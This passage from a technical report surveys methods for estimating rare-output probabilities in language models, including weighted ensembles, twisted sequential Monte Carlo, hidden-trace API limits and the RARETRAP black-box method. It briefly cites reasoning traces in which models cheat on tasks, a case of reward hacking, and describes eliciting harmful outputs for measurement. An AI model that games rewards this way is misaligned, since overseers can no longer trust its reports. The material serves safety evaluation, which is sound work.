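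Outputs in Karan and Du's experiments averaged 679 tokens on MATH-500, and results are weaker on harder problems with longer outputs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran their sampler on AIME questions with Qwen3-4B-Base and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Accuracy on the 2025 questions was 13.8%, against 9.6% for standard sampling, but both methods scored 10.0% on 90 questions from 2022 to 2024. The sampler also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The repetition resembles what happened with TinyStories, and a similar drift in a rare-answer chain would waste steps on traces that never reach an answer.

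Longer outputs also require much more computation. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates N · T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of attempts per block, T the output length and B the block size. This factor is about 8.8 at 679 tokens, but would be 130 at 10,000 tokens with the same settings. The Nottingham sampler doesn't build its text in blocks, so each step on a 10,000-token trace would generate about 5,000 tokens. Eight million steps, as in the TinyStories experiment, would then generate 40 billion tokens for one prompt. Direct sampling can estimate a P of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% using 100 billion tokens, so the method would be worthwhile only with much shorter chains or for much rarer answers.

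## Copying promising partial traces: weighted ensembles and sequential Monte Carlo

Splitting extends many partial texts at once. Unlike a chain that cuts and regrows text, it never has to undo an early choice. At intervals, it copies the partial texts that seem headed for the rare answer, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the copying and dropping don't bias the estimate.

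Suppose P is one in a million, and an output reaches the rare answer by passing six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The program starts 1,000 outputs. About 100 pass the first stage, and the program copies each of them ten times to get back to 1,000. It does the same at every later stage, then multiplies the six pass rates to estimate P. Each rate has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, so the estimate has a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million outputs to match that. If the stages are equally long, the program generates no more text than 1,000 complete outputs.

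This idealised example assumes that the program can detect when an output passes a stage, and that all outputs that pass a stage are equally likely to pass the next one. With real text, the program has to estimate which partial outputs are promising, and the savings depend on how accurate the estimates are.

### How a weighted ensemble works

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by researchers at Tulane University, adapts a form of splitting that chemists use to simulate rare molecular events. The program starts with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats four steps:

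1. **Continue.** The target model adds a fixed number of tokens to every output.
2. **Group.** The program sorts the partial outputs into groups that seem to have similar prospects.
3. **Copy or drop.** Each group gets about the same number of places. The program fills them by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights, so it may draw one member several times and another not at all.
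4. **Reweight.** The group's total weight is shared equally among its new members.

The estimate of P is the total weight of the finished outputs that show the rare behaviour.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 partial outputs look promising at the first checkpoint. Together they have a weight of 0.01, and the other 990 have a weight of 0.99. With 500 places per group, the program copies each promising output about 50 times, and each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The ordinary outputs that survive have a weight of 0.00198 each. If 5% of the promising copies go on to show the rare behaviour and none of the others do, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002, or 0.0005, which is the correct probability (1% times 5%). The relative error is about 37%, and direct sampling would need about 14,000 outputs to match it.

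As in the Nottingham method, the target model writes all the text, so token-level mismatch can't build up. With m groups of equal size, each output's weight is also at most about m/N after the copying step.

### Why any grouping is unbiased

The proof follows one quantity, the sum of each partial output's weight times its prefix value (its chance of ending in the rare answer).

At the start, every output is empty and has a prefix value of P, so the weighted sum of the prefix values is P. Adding tokens from the target model can raise or lower an output's prefix value, but on average leaves it unchanged. Copying also leaves the sum unchanged on average. In a group with total weight W and n places, the program draws an output of weight u an average of n·u/W times, and each copy weighs W/n, so the output's copies have an average total weight of u. When the outputs are finished, their prefix values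 are all 1 or 0 and the sum is the estimate, which therefore has an average of P.

This argument holds for any grouping rule that uses only what is known by the current checkpoint and leaves at least one place for every nonempty group. The rule can be arbitrary, and it can change from one checkpoint to the next.

The grouping does affect the variance. Copying adds this much at each checkpoint:

Σ over groups of (W²/n) · (variance of the prefix value within the group)

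If all the members of a group have the same prefix value, copying adds no variance, whichever members the program keeps. The signal used for grouping therefore only has to put outputs with similar prefix values together, and doesn't need to estimate those values accurately. The rest of the variance comes from the text the model writes between checkpoints, which changes the prefix values at random. An output's contribution to this variance is proportional to its squared weight, so it helps to have many low-weight copies where the outcome is most uncertain.

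The Tulane researchers also work out that the best number of places for each group is proportional to the group's weight times the standard deviation of its members' prefix values at the next checkpoint. Nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, so the experiments give every group the same number of places. More groups are then not always better, because each gets fewer places. Doubling the number of groups helps only if it reduces a weighted measure of the variation within groups by more than half. Splitting off 1% of the outputs for a reason unrelated to the rare answer nearly doubles the variance from that checkpoint.

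### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A weighted ensemble is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that extend, reweight and resample a set of partial samples. Instead of sorting partial outputs into groups, one can train a model to estimate their prefix values. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) do this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They call the learned estimate a twist function, ψ. It affects both the choice of tokens and the copying:

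- The program draws each next token with a probability proportional to p(token) · ψ(prefix with that token), which favours tokens that lead towards the rare answer.
- It multiplies the output's weight by the sum of these products over all possible tokens, divided by ψ(prefix). From time to time it copies heavy outputs and drops light ones.

If ψ were exactly the prefix value, the sum over tokens would equal ψ(prefix), every factor after the first token would be 1, and the outputs would follow the trace posterior. A learned ψ is approximate, so the weights become unequal and the copying step has to correct them.

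Regular copying can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when small mismatches add up over long traces. The earlier proposal is off by 0.002 nats per token, or 20 nats over 10,000 tokens, and would need about 485 million samples by the KL rule. If the program resamples 20 times, once per nat of mismatch, and the log-weights are roughly normal, each stage adds a relative variance of about 6.4/N, so about 13,000 traces are enough for a 10% error. The number of traces needed now grows in proportion to the length instead of exponentially. This calculation assumes that ψ is accurate at each checkpoint. If it isn't, the program may drop traces that would have reached the answer.

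Zhao and colleagues also bound the answer from both sides. Averaging the logarithm of the estimate over runs gives a lower bound on ln P, for the same reason as with the evidence lower bound. For an upper bound, they include one genuine sample from the posterior among the partial outputs and make sure that it survives every copying step. With a single trace and no copying, the lower bound is the evidence lower bound itself, which is KL(q || q*) below ln P, and the upper bound is

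E_q*[ln(w · s)] = ln P + KL(q* || q)

If the bounds are close, the proposal matches the posterior in both directions. The upper bound can also expose a route that the proposal has missed. In the earlier toy example, the proposal rarely takes route C, but 69% of genuine hits come from it. A C trace has a w · s of 20, and a probability can't exceed 1, so one C trace would reveal the problem.

The drawback is that someone has to find the genuine sample, which takes about 100,000 runs of the target model on average when P is 1 in 100,000. That is still a hundredth of the runs direct sampling needs to estimate P with a 10% error.

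### A gain of two on 20-token stories

The Tulane researchers compared their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' steered proposals. In the main test, a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room. The event was a continuation that a classifier scored as toxic. Each continuation was 20 tokens long, and the program regrouped the partial texts every 4 tokens.

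Of the several signals tried for grouping partial stories, the simplest was the classifier's toxicity score for the text so far. Most partial stories are harmless, so the program set group boundaries at the median score, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th and so on, which gives the rare high scores their own groups. But because the score measures how toxic the text already is, it provides little information after only four tokens. The hybrid versions therefore first clustered the model's internal activations, then switched to the score at token 8.

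Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples per run, and the researchers report 40 runs. The reference value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from about a million direct samples. The row for direct sampling and the gains for the two trained methods were calculated for this report, with the formula used for the other gains.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain over direct sampling |
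|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 (calculated) |
| Steered proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.63 (calculated) |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
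| Weighted ensemble, best hybrid | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The gain is the factor by which the method reduces the number of samples needed for a given precision. The published gains match the published spreads only if the spreads are standard deviations between runs, so a single run of the best version was typically off by about 160%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 3.7 million partial stories, compared with 8 million for direct sampling.

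The average estimates don't show which method is more accurate, because the reference value they are compared with is based on about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by 28%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* reports that the best hybrid's average is 4% away from the reference and the steered proposal's is 35% away, but every average in the table is within one standard error of the reference.

The spreads are more informative, though a standard deviation from 40 skewed values is imprecise. The number of runs is unclear, because a share of 2.9% is impossible with 40 runs and the zero rates of the weighted ensembles fit 34. The best hybrid is one of several the researchers tried. Another, which clusters activations from a different layer, has a gain of 1.01.

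The comparison disadvantages the trained methods because they used 10,240 of their 14,336 samples for training. If only the other 4,096 counted, their gains would be about 1.6 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 2.2 for steering. Training a proposal once and then drawing a very large sample from it would bring the gains close to those figures, so the weighted ensemble's advantage here is mainly that it needs no training.

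The effective sample size is again misleading. For the best hybrid it is 752, and that many independent hits would give an error of about 4%. The actual error is 160%, because most of the toxic stories are copies that share their opening words. The random groups have the highest effective sample size in the paper, 4,085, yet 91% of their runs produced no toxic story. The error of a weighted ensemble therefore has to be estimated by repeating the whole procedure.

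### Harmful requests and a wider event

The second test used requests from StrongREJECT, with five runs of 1,024 samples each and a reference of 10,000 direct samples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. The last column is the calculated standard deviation of an estimate from 1,024 direct samples.

| Request type | Reference | Twisted | Steered | Best weighted ensemble | Spread of direct sampling |
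|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble came closest to the reference each time. But two of these events are not rare. For the disinformation request, 1,024 direct samples give a relative error of about 19%. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the weighted ensemble was no more precise than direct sampling on that request and less precise on the hate request, but it had a gain of about five on the illegal goods request. If the figures are standard errors over the five runs, that gain disappears. Even if they are standard deviations, the evidence for a gain is weak, because a standard deviation from five runs can easily be off by a factor of two.

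The steered proposal seems to have been badly tuned in this test, since it produced the harmful disinformation in only 2.3% of its outputs, less often than the unsteered target model. Both trained methods had only 768 samples for training and 256 for the estimate. The result shows that they can fail with so few samples, but it provides little evidence about how a well-tuned proposal would perform.

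A third test gives clearer evidence of an advantage for the hybrid weighted ensembles. The Tulane researchers ran each method on a story prompt with a strict toxicity threshold. They then lowered the threshold, which raised the event's probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the same samples to estimate the new probability. The trained methods' estimates were about 60% too low, while those of the hybrid weighted ensembles were within about 2% of the reference.

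The proof that the estimate is unbiased holds for any event, including one chosen after the run. A proposal trained for the narrow event, by contrast, avoids mildly toxic stories, which make up 85% of the wider event. Letting the target model write a fixed share of the outputs from beginning to end, as described earlier, would also cover these stories, but not very efficiently.

With a reasoning model, we could similarly use one set of weighted traces to estimate the probability of every answer to a prompt, or of harm under both a stricter and a looser definition. All the estimates would be unbiased, but those for answers that the grouping did not favour could be very noisy.

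### Can anyone tell where a trace is heading?

Splitting a reasoning trace requires some sign of its prefix value long before the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how this value changes along a trace and tested whether language models can detect the changes from the text.

They had Qwen3 models solve maths problems and divided each solution into steps at the blank lines. At every step, they had the model write 50 new continuations and measured the share that reached the same final answer as the original. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed this share by more than 10 percentage points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and even fewer were with it on.

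Steps that look alike can differ greatly in importance. In one geometry solution, the model writes that it may have made a mistake in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer doesn't change. Later it writes that the mistake may be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers asked language models to rate the importance of each step, and also fine-tuned models, called critics, to predict the values. They scored both on how well they picked out consequential steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measured values are noisy, they calculated a ceiling for the scores by comparing one half of the continuations with the other. On problems similar to the critics' training data, the best model without fine-tuning scored about a ninth of the ceiling. On these problems, the critics scored 0.28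 to 0.30 for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling. For correct solutions, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, and the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64.

This is only indirectly discouraging for splitting, because a splitting program only has to tell high values from low ones after the value jumps, not find the exact step where it jumps. Internal activations might also reveal more than the text does, and the critics' better results on wrong answers are encouraging, since many rare answers are wrong. But Du and colleagues warn that part of this advantage may be spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. Splitting can't help with a change that comes so late, but scoring the answer instead of sampling it can, because it uses the exact probability of that last step.

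With thinking on, the value climbed gradually on the way to a wrong answer in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%, where "suddenly" means that a single step accounted for at least half of the climb. With thinking off, sudden climbs were more common, at 48 to 56%. Splitting needs gradual climbs, so the result for the thinking model is encouraging.

But these answers were common enough that each turned up among ten solutions to a problem. With 50 continuations per step, the researchers could not have detected a prefix value rising from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, because at either value the continuations would usually not include the answer at all. Most of the increase in prefix value on the way to a rare answer happens in this range, and no published study appears to have measured it.

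Resampling also takes too much compute to serve as the signal itself. A trace of 300 steps would need 15,000 continuations at 50 per step, and far more to measure small values. As with the regrowing chains, the sampler can instead interrupt each partial trace, force an answer and compute the probability of a* at that point. This takes one pass over a few tokens, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the signal is useless. The idea follows from the method but is untested for rare answers.

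### Sequential Monte Carlo on long traces

The closest existing experiment on long traces uses Wang and colleagues' Decoupled Marginal Sharpening. The method's last stage, described earlier, averages answer probabilities over 16 traces from a sequential Monte Carlo sampler. On competition mathematics, these traces can be up to 16,256 tokens long.

Like Karan and Du's sampler, this one targets a power distribution, but over the traces alone and with an α only slightly above 1. It makes no adjustment for the first 1,024 tokens, then raises the exponent gradually. Every 64 tokens it computes the effective sample size, and if this is below 8, it copies the traces with larger weights and drops some of the others. It does this before drawing the next token, so the copies can diverge immediately.

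Even an α of 1.005 has a strong effect on long traces. If the log-probabilities of two traces differ by 500 nats, their weights differ by a factor of about 12. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of copying on Qwen3-8B's answers to competition problems. The last column is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 candidates.

| Version | Original traces with surviving descendants (of 16) | Effective sample size | Chance of selecting a correct answer | Problems with a correct candidate |
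|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copying | 8.2 | 12.2 | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| Without copying | 16 | 4.0 | 72.1% | 80.0% |

The sampler copied traces only 1.4 times per problem on average, but this eliminated about half of the original traces. The researchers call this loss path collapse. The effective sample size doesn't reveal it, because copies count as separate traces. To limit the loss, they divided the 16 traces into eight pairs and allowed copying only within a pair, so at least eight originals always survive. This raised the chance of selecting a correct answer to 76.8%. Leaving α at 1 did just as well, at 76.9%.

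These results concern accuracy. The sampler is unsuited to estimating P because it favours likely traces and would tend to drop the unusual ones that lead to a rare answer. Only α = 1 gives the model's own answer probabilities, but then all the weights stay equal, so the sampler never copies a partial trace and the method reduces to averaging s(r) over ordinary traces.

One could combine its final stage with a weighted ensemble. The ensemble would group partial traces by their apparent prospects of reaching a*, and the estimate would be

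P̂ = Σ_i w_i · s(r_i)

where w_i is the ensemble weight of trace i. This is unbiased by the same argument as before. No published experiment appears to have tried it.

Path collapse would be a serious problem for such an ensemble. With a checkpoint every 4 tokens, as in the story experiment, a 10,000-token trace would have 2,500 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the program redraws the members of every group at random, even when the group needs no change. In a group of 500 that exchanges few members with other groups, all the traces would descend from a single trace after roughly 1,000 rounds. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would depend on a handful of early choices. Placing checkpoints several hundred tokens apart would reduce the collapse, as would a drawing rule that keeps one copy of every trace when possible.

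Running a large ensemble also takes a lot of compute. On competition problems, Wang and colleagues needed about 705 seconds on an H100 GPU to generate 16 traces with Qwen3-8B. At that rate, an ensemble of 14,336 traces would take about a week per prompt, although larger batches would use the hardware more efficiently. Traces also finish at different times, so comparing them at token 3,000 means comparing some that are nearly done with others that have barely started.

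### A late turn without warning

Splitting doesn't help if the prefix value stays at P until a sudden change. Suppose a model works through a problem correctly for 8,000 tokens, then miscopies a digit in one trace out of 100,000, and nothing in the earlier text affects the chance of this error. Every partial trace has the same prefix value until then, so none is more promising to copy than another. At that point, each trace has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the error, the same as in direct sampling.

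Splitting can increase the variance. In the earlier example, 500 traces weigh 0.00198 each and 500 weigh 0.00002 each. If the signal that separates the two groups is unrelated to the slip, the 1,000 traces are equivalent to only about 510 equally weighted ones, and the variance is nearly twice that of direct sampling.

A mixture of routes is harder to detect. Suppose half of P comes from traces that show early signs of the answer they will reach, and half from sudden slips. An ensemble can estimate the first half precisely. With 1,000 traces, it will miss the slips in about 99.5% of runs and give an estimate of half the true probability, with little spread between runs. In the remaining runs, a slip is usually equally likely to come from either group. If it comes from the heavy group, it will add 0.00198 to the estimate, about 200 times P.

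EleutherAI's reward-hacking traces suggest that this worry is realistic. Cheating was usually mentioned late in those traces or not at all, so an ensemble that grouped traces by whether they mentioned it would have copied the wrong ones for most of their length.

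## What can be estimated when the trace is hidden

Reweighting requires the probability of each trace, and splitting requires a way to restart a trace partway through. Anthropic and OpenAI don't give users trace probabilities for their commercial reasoning models, and they let users restart a trace only at a few points. Users can still use direct sampling on a fixed prompt. They can also estimate how common a behaviour is across a population of prompts, but that is a different quantity from the probability of one answer to one prompt.

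### What the developers expose

According to Anthropic's API guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace. Users get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, no text. They also get an encrypted copy of the trace, which they can send back in later requests. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, with optional summaries and encrypted reasoning. OpenAI also gives users the number of reasoning tokens.

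According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the company encrypts traces to stop people from copying Claude's abilities without permission through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

Token probabilities are missing too. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In 2025, Microsoft listed the same restriction for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service. Claude's reasoning blocks contain the summary and the encrypted copy, but no probabilities.

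Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject requests in which the user writes the beginning of the response. The newest ones reject any change to the temperature or top-p, so an outsider can't make unusual traces more common by raising the temperature. Their default top-p is 0.99, which gives some traces a probability of exactly zero.

Open-weight models have none of these restrictions. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how users can read that model's raw trace. Some hosting companies, such as Cerebras, return the reasoning text of the models they run. For reweighting, the user also needs either a host that scores text the user supplies or a copy of the model to run.

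| | Raw trace | Probabilities of trace tokens | Restart from a partial trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 and later | No, at most a summary | No | Only after a completed turn or tool call |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | No, at most a summary | No | Only after a completed turn or tool call |
| Open-weight model run by the user | Yes | Yes | Anywhere |

### What remains for a fixed prompt

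A summary can't replace the trace in an importance weight because many different traces could have the same summary. Putting the summary into the prompt and asking for an answer doesn't help either, because that measures how the model responds to a different prompt.

Splitting may still be possible for models that use tools. When a model calls a tool, such as a search engine, it stops until the user's program returns the result. The program could save the conversation at that point and return the same result several times, producing several independent continuations of the same hidden reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, which shares its title with the support article, confirms that saved reasoning stays valid if the program only adds messages at the end. The program could then group the continuations by their visible actions. This use of the interface appears untested,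 and it doesn't help with a maths problem that the model solves in one uninterrupted trace. Adding a tool just to create stopping points would change the prompt and therefore P.

In all other cases, the only option is direct sampling, with its 3/n bound. Showing with 95% confidence that P is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a hit. At 10,000 tokens per trace, that is 300 million tokens, and both companies charge for reasoning tokens that the user never sees. The resulting bound applies to the whole service, including any filter that blocks requests before the model answers.

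### RARETRAP: random prompts instead of random traces

An outsider who can't choose the traces can still choose the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called RARETRAP, which estimates from the responses alone how often a prompt drawn from a known distribution leads to an extreme response.

Each prompt starts as a list z of 200 independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A formula turns z into 40 points in the embedding space of a "surrogate" model, which is the space where that model represents tokens as vectors:

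e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) · Q · R_ℓ · z

Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token vectors, Q maps the 200 numbers into the larger space, and R_ℓ is a rotation for position ℓ in the prompt. The program draws Q and the rotations at random once and keeps them fixed. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the target model. This process doesn't ensure that the tokens form a sensible request, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

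The ten open-weight models used greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random, and it determined whether the behaviour occurred. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used their default sampling settings, so the response was also random and the probability is over both prompts and responses. The procedure can still estimate this probability because it keeps or rejects each prompt together with its response.

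They scored two kinds of behaviour:

- **Over-generation** is the number of tokens generated, with a usual threshold of 20,000.
- **Repetition** is 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄, where D_n is the share of the response's n-token sequences that are distinct. The threshold is 0.99, which a response reaches if, for example, only about 21% of its two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct.

The estimator is subset simulation, a form of splitting from structural engineering:

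1. Draw 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them pass the threshold, report that share and stop.
2. Otherwise, draw 800 more and set an intermediate threshold that the most extreme 10% of responses pass. Keep those 100 lists z as starting points.
3. From each starting point, take nine random steps. A step adds a small random number to each of the 200 values and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the normal distribution. The program then queries the target with the new prompt and keeps it only if the response still passes the intermediate threshold. If not, it counts the old prompt again.
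4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000 until the intermediate threshold reaches the final one.

The estimate is the product of one factor of 0.1 for each intermediate threshold and the share of the last set that passes the final threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 335 of the last 1,000 responses reached the final threshold of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

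This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with as many queries would expect 1.2 hits and have a relative error of about 90%. The error of subset simulation would be about 17% if all the samples were independent, and about 46% if the ten prompts in each chain were no more informative than one. (These are rough calculations that ignore dependence between the levels.)

### What RARETRAP found

| Model | Reasoning effort | Threshold (tokens) | Estimated probability | Queries |
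|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 6,000 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 20,000 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4 | extra high | 20,000 | 0.013 | 1,900 |

In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the user received no text. An outsider can detect this because the API hides the trace but reports its token count. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts for Claude, so the estimate for Claude partly measures the filter.

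The open-weight models have about 7 to 30 billion parameters. With the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, their over-generation probabilities ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of the 40 tests on these models, the procedure stopped after the first 200 prompts. The paper's claim that the procedure works with "as few as 200 evaluations" therefore refers to ordinary direct sampling of common events.

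The prompt distribution matters about as much as the model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of over-generation was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens lowered the probability from 1% to 0.086%.

To check the estimates, Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times on each of four test cases and compared the averages with direct sampling. All four averages were within the 95% confidence intervals from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that this comparison covers.

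Another of their experiments suggests how uncertain a single estimate is. When they raised the length threshold for Qwen3-14B from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 0.76%. Responses that pass the higher threshold can't be more common than those that pass the lower one, so the increase must come from sampling error or from a change in the setup, such as a newly drawn Q. Nemotron-Nano-9B showed a similar increase.

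Subset simulation needs a graded score, as do the chains that cut and regrow text. Length works as a score because a response of 1,700 tokens is closer to the threshold than one of 500. To estimate the probability of one particular wrong answer, an outsider would need a score computed from the visible answer, such as its distance from a target number.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

RARETRAP gives one probability for a whole population of prompts. A result of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has that probability, or that one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the behaviour. Jones and colleagues study how the probability varies between prompts and forecast the highest probability that will occur when a model receives many more prompts.

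They start with an elicitation probability P for each query in an evaluation set and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the upper tail of such scores has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. Along the line, −ln P shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries have a P of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a P of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000, and dividing once more gives 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the top query in 100,000.

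In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each test used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict results for 10,000 or more. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
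|---|---|---|
| Highest P among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with P above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, with one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest P were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest P, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

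The fit uses only ten points, so the forecast depends heavily on which queries are in the evaluation. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. The tests covered far fewer queries than the billions a deployed model might receive.

### Adapting the forecast to hidden reasoning

In the main tests, P was the probability of a fixed output or of a key word within it, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. This shortcut doesn't work when the model reasons before answering.

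In a smaller experiment that used only visible outputs, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error for the highest P was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the highest P would exceed 50%. An outsider could run the same experiment on a model with hidden traces. But these probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred responses, so the result provides little evidence about much rarer behaviour.

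For rarer behaviour, picking the ten highest estimates also introduces bias. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true P of 0.1%, and an evaluator draws 100 responses to each. About five queries will produce two or more hits by chance, and about 90 will produce one. The ten highest estimates will then be around 1% or 2%, ten to twenty times too high, and the fitted line will falsely indicate a dangerous tail. More accurate estimates of P for each query would reduce this bias. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as one way to get them, but only the developer can do that when the trace is hidden.

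### What a developer could report and an outsider could check

A developer has the weights and the traces, so it can use any of the estimators on its own model. For each prompt, it could publish the estimate of P along with the definition of the event, the sampling settings, the output limit, and whether filters were on. It could also publish the number of direct samples and hits, and an upper bound on the contribution of traces that the proposal may have missed. Direct sampling is practical for events with a P of around 1 in 1,000, so comparing its results with the estimator's on those events would show whether the estimator works on that model at all.

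An outsider can catch large errors in such a report but not small ones. If the developer reports a P of 1 in a million and is right, 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of producing a hit, so a single hit is strong evidence against the claim. If the true P is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 runs will produce a hit about 95% of the time. But if it is 1 in 100,000, ten times the reported value, 10,000 runs will still produce no hit about 90% of the time.

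Pooling many prompts makes the check more sensitive. Suppose the reported probabilities for 1,000 prompts average 1 in 10,000, and an outsider runs each prompt 100 times. If the estimates are right, there should be about ten hits in total, and 40 hits would show that the estimates are too low on average. The outsider should choose the prompts, so that the developer can't select ones where its estimator works. This check takes about a billion tokens at 10,000 per trace, and it can't show which individual estimates are wrong.

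A developer could also let outsiders do some of the estimation without revealing any traces. Averaging s(r) requires only one number per trace, the probability of a* given that trace. An API could generate a hidden trace, score an answer the outsider supplies, and return its probability. The outsider would have to trust the scoring, but could test it on common answers by comparing the average score with how often the model gives each answer.
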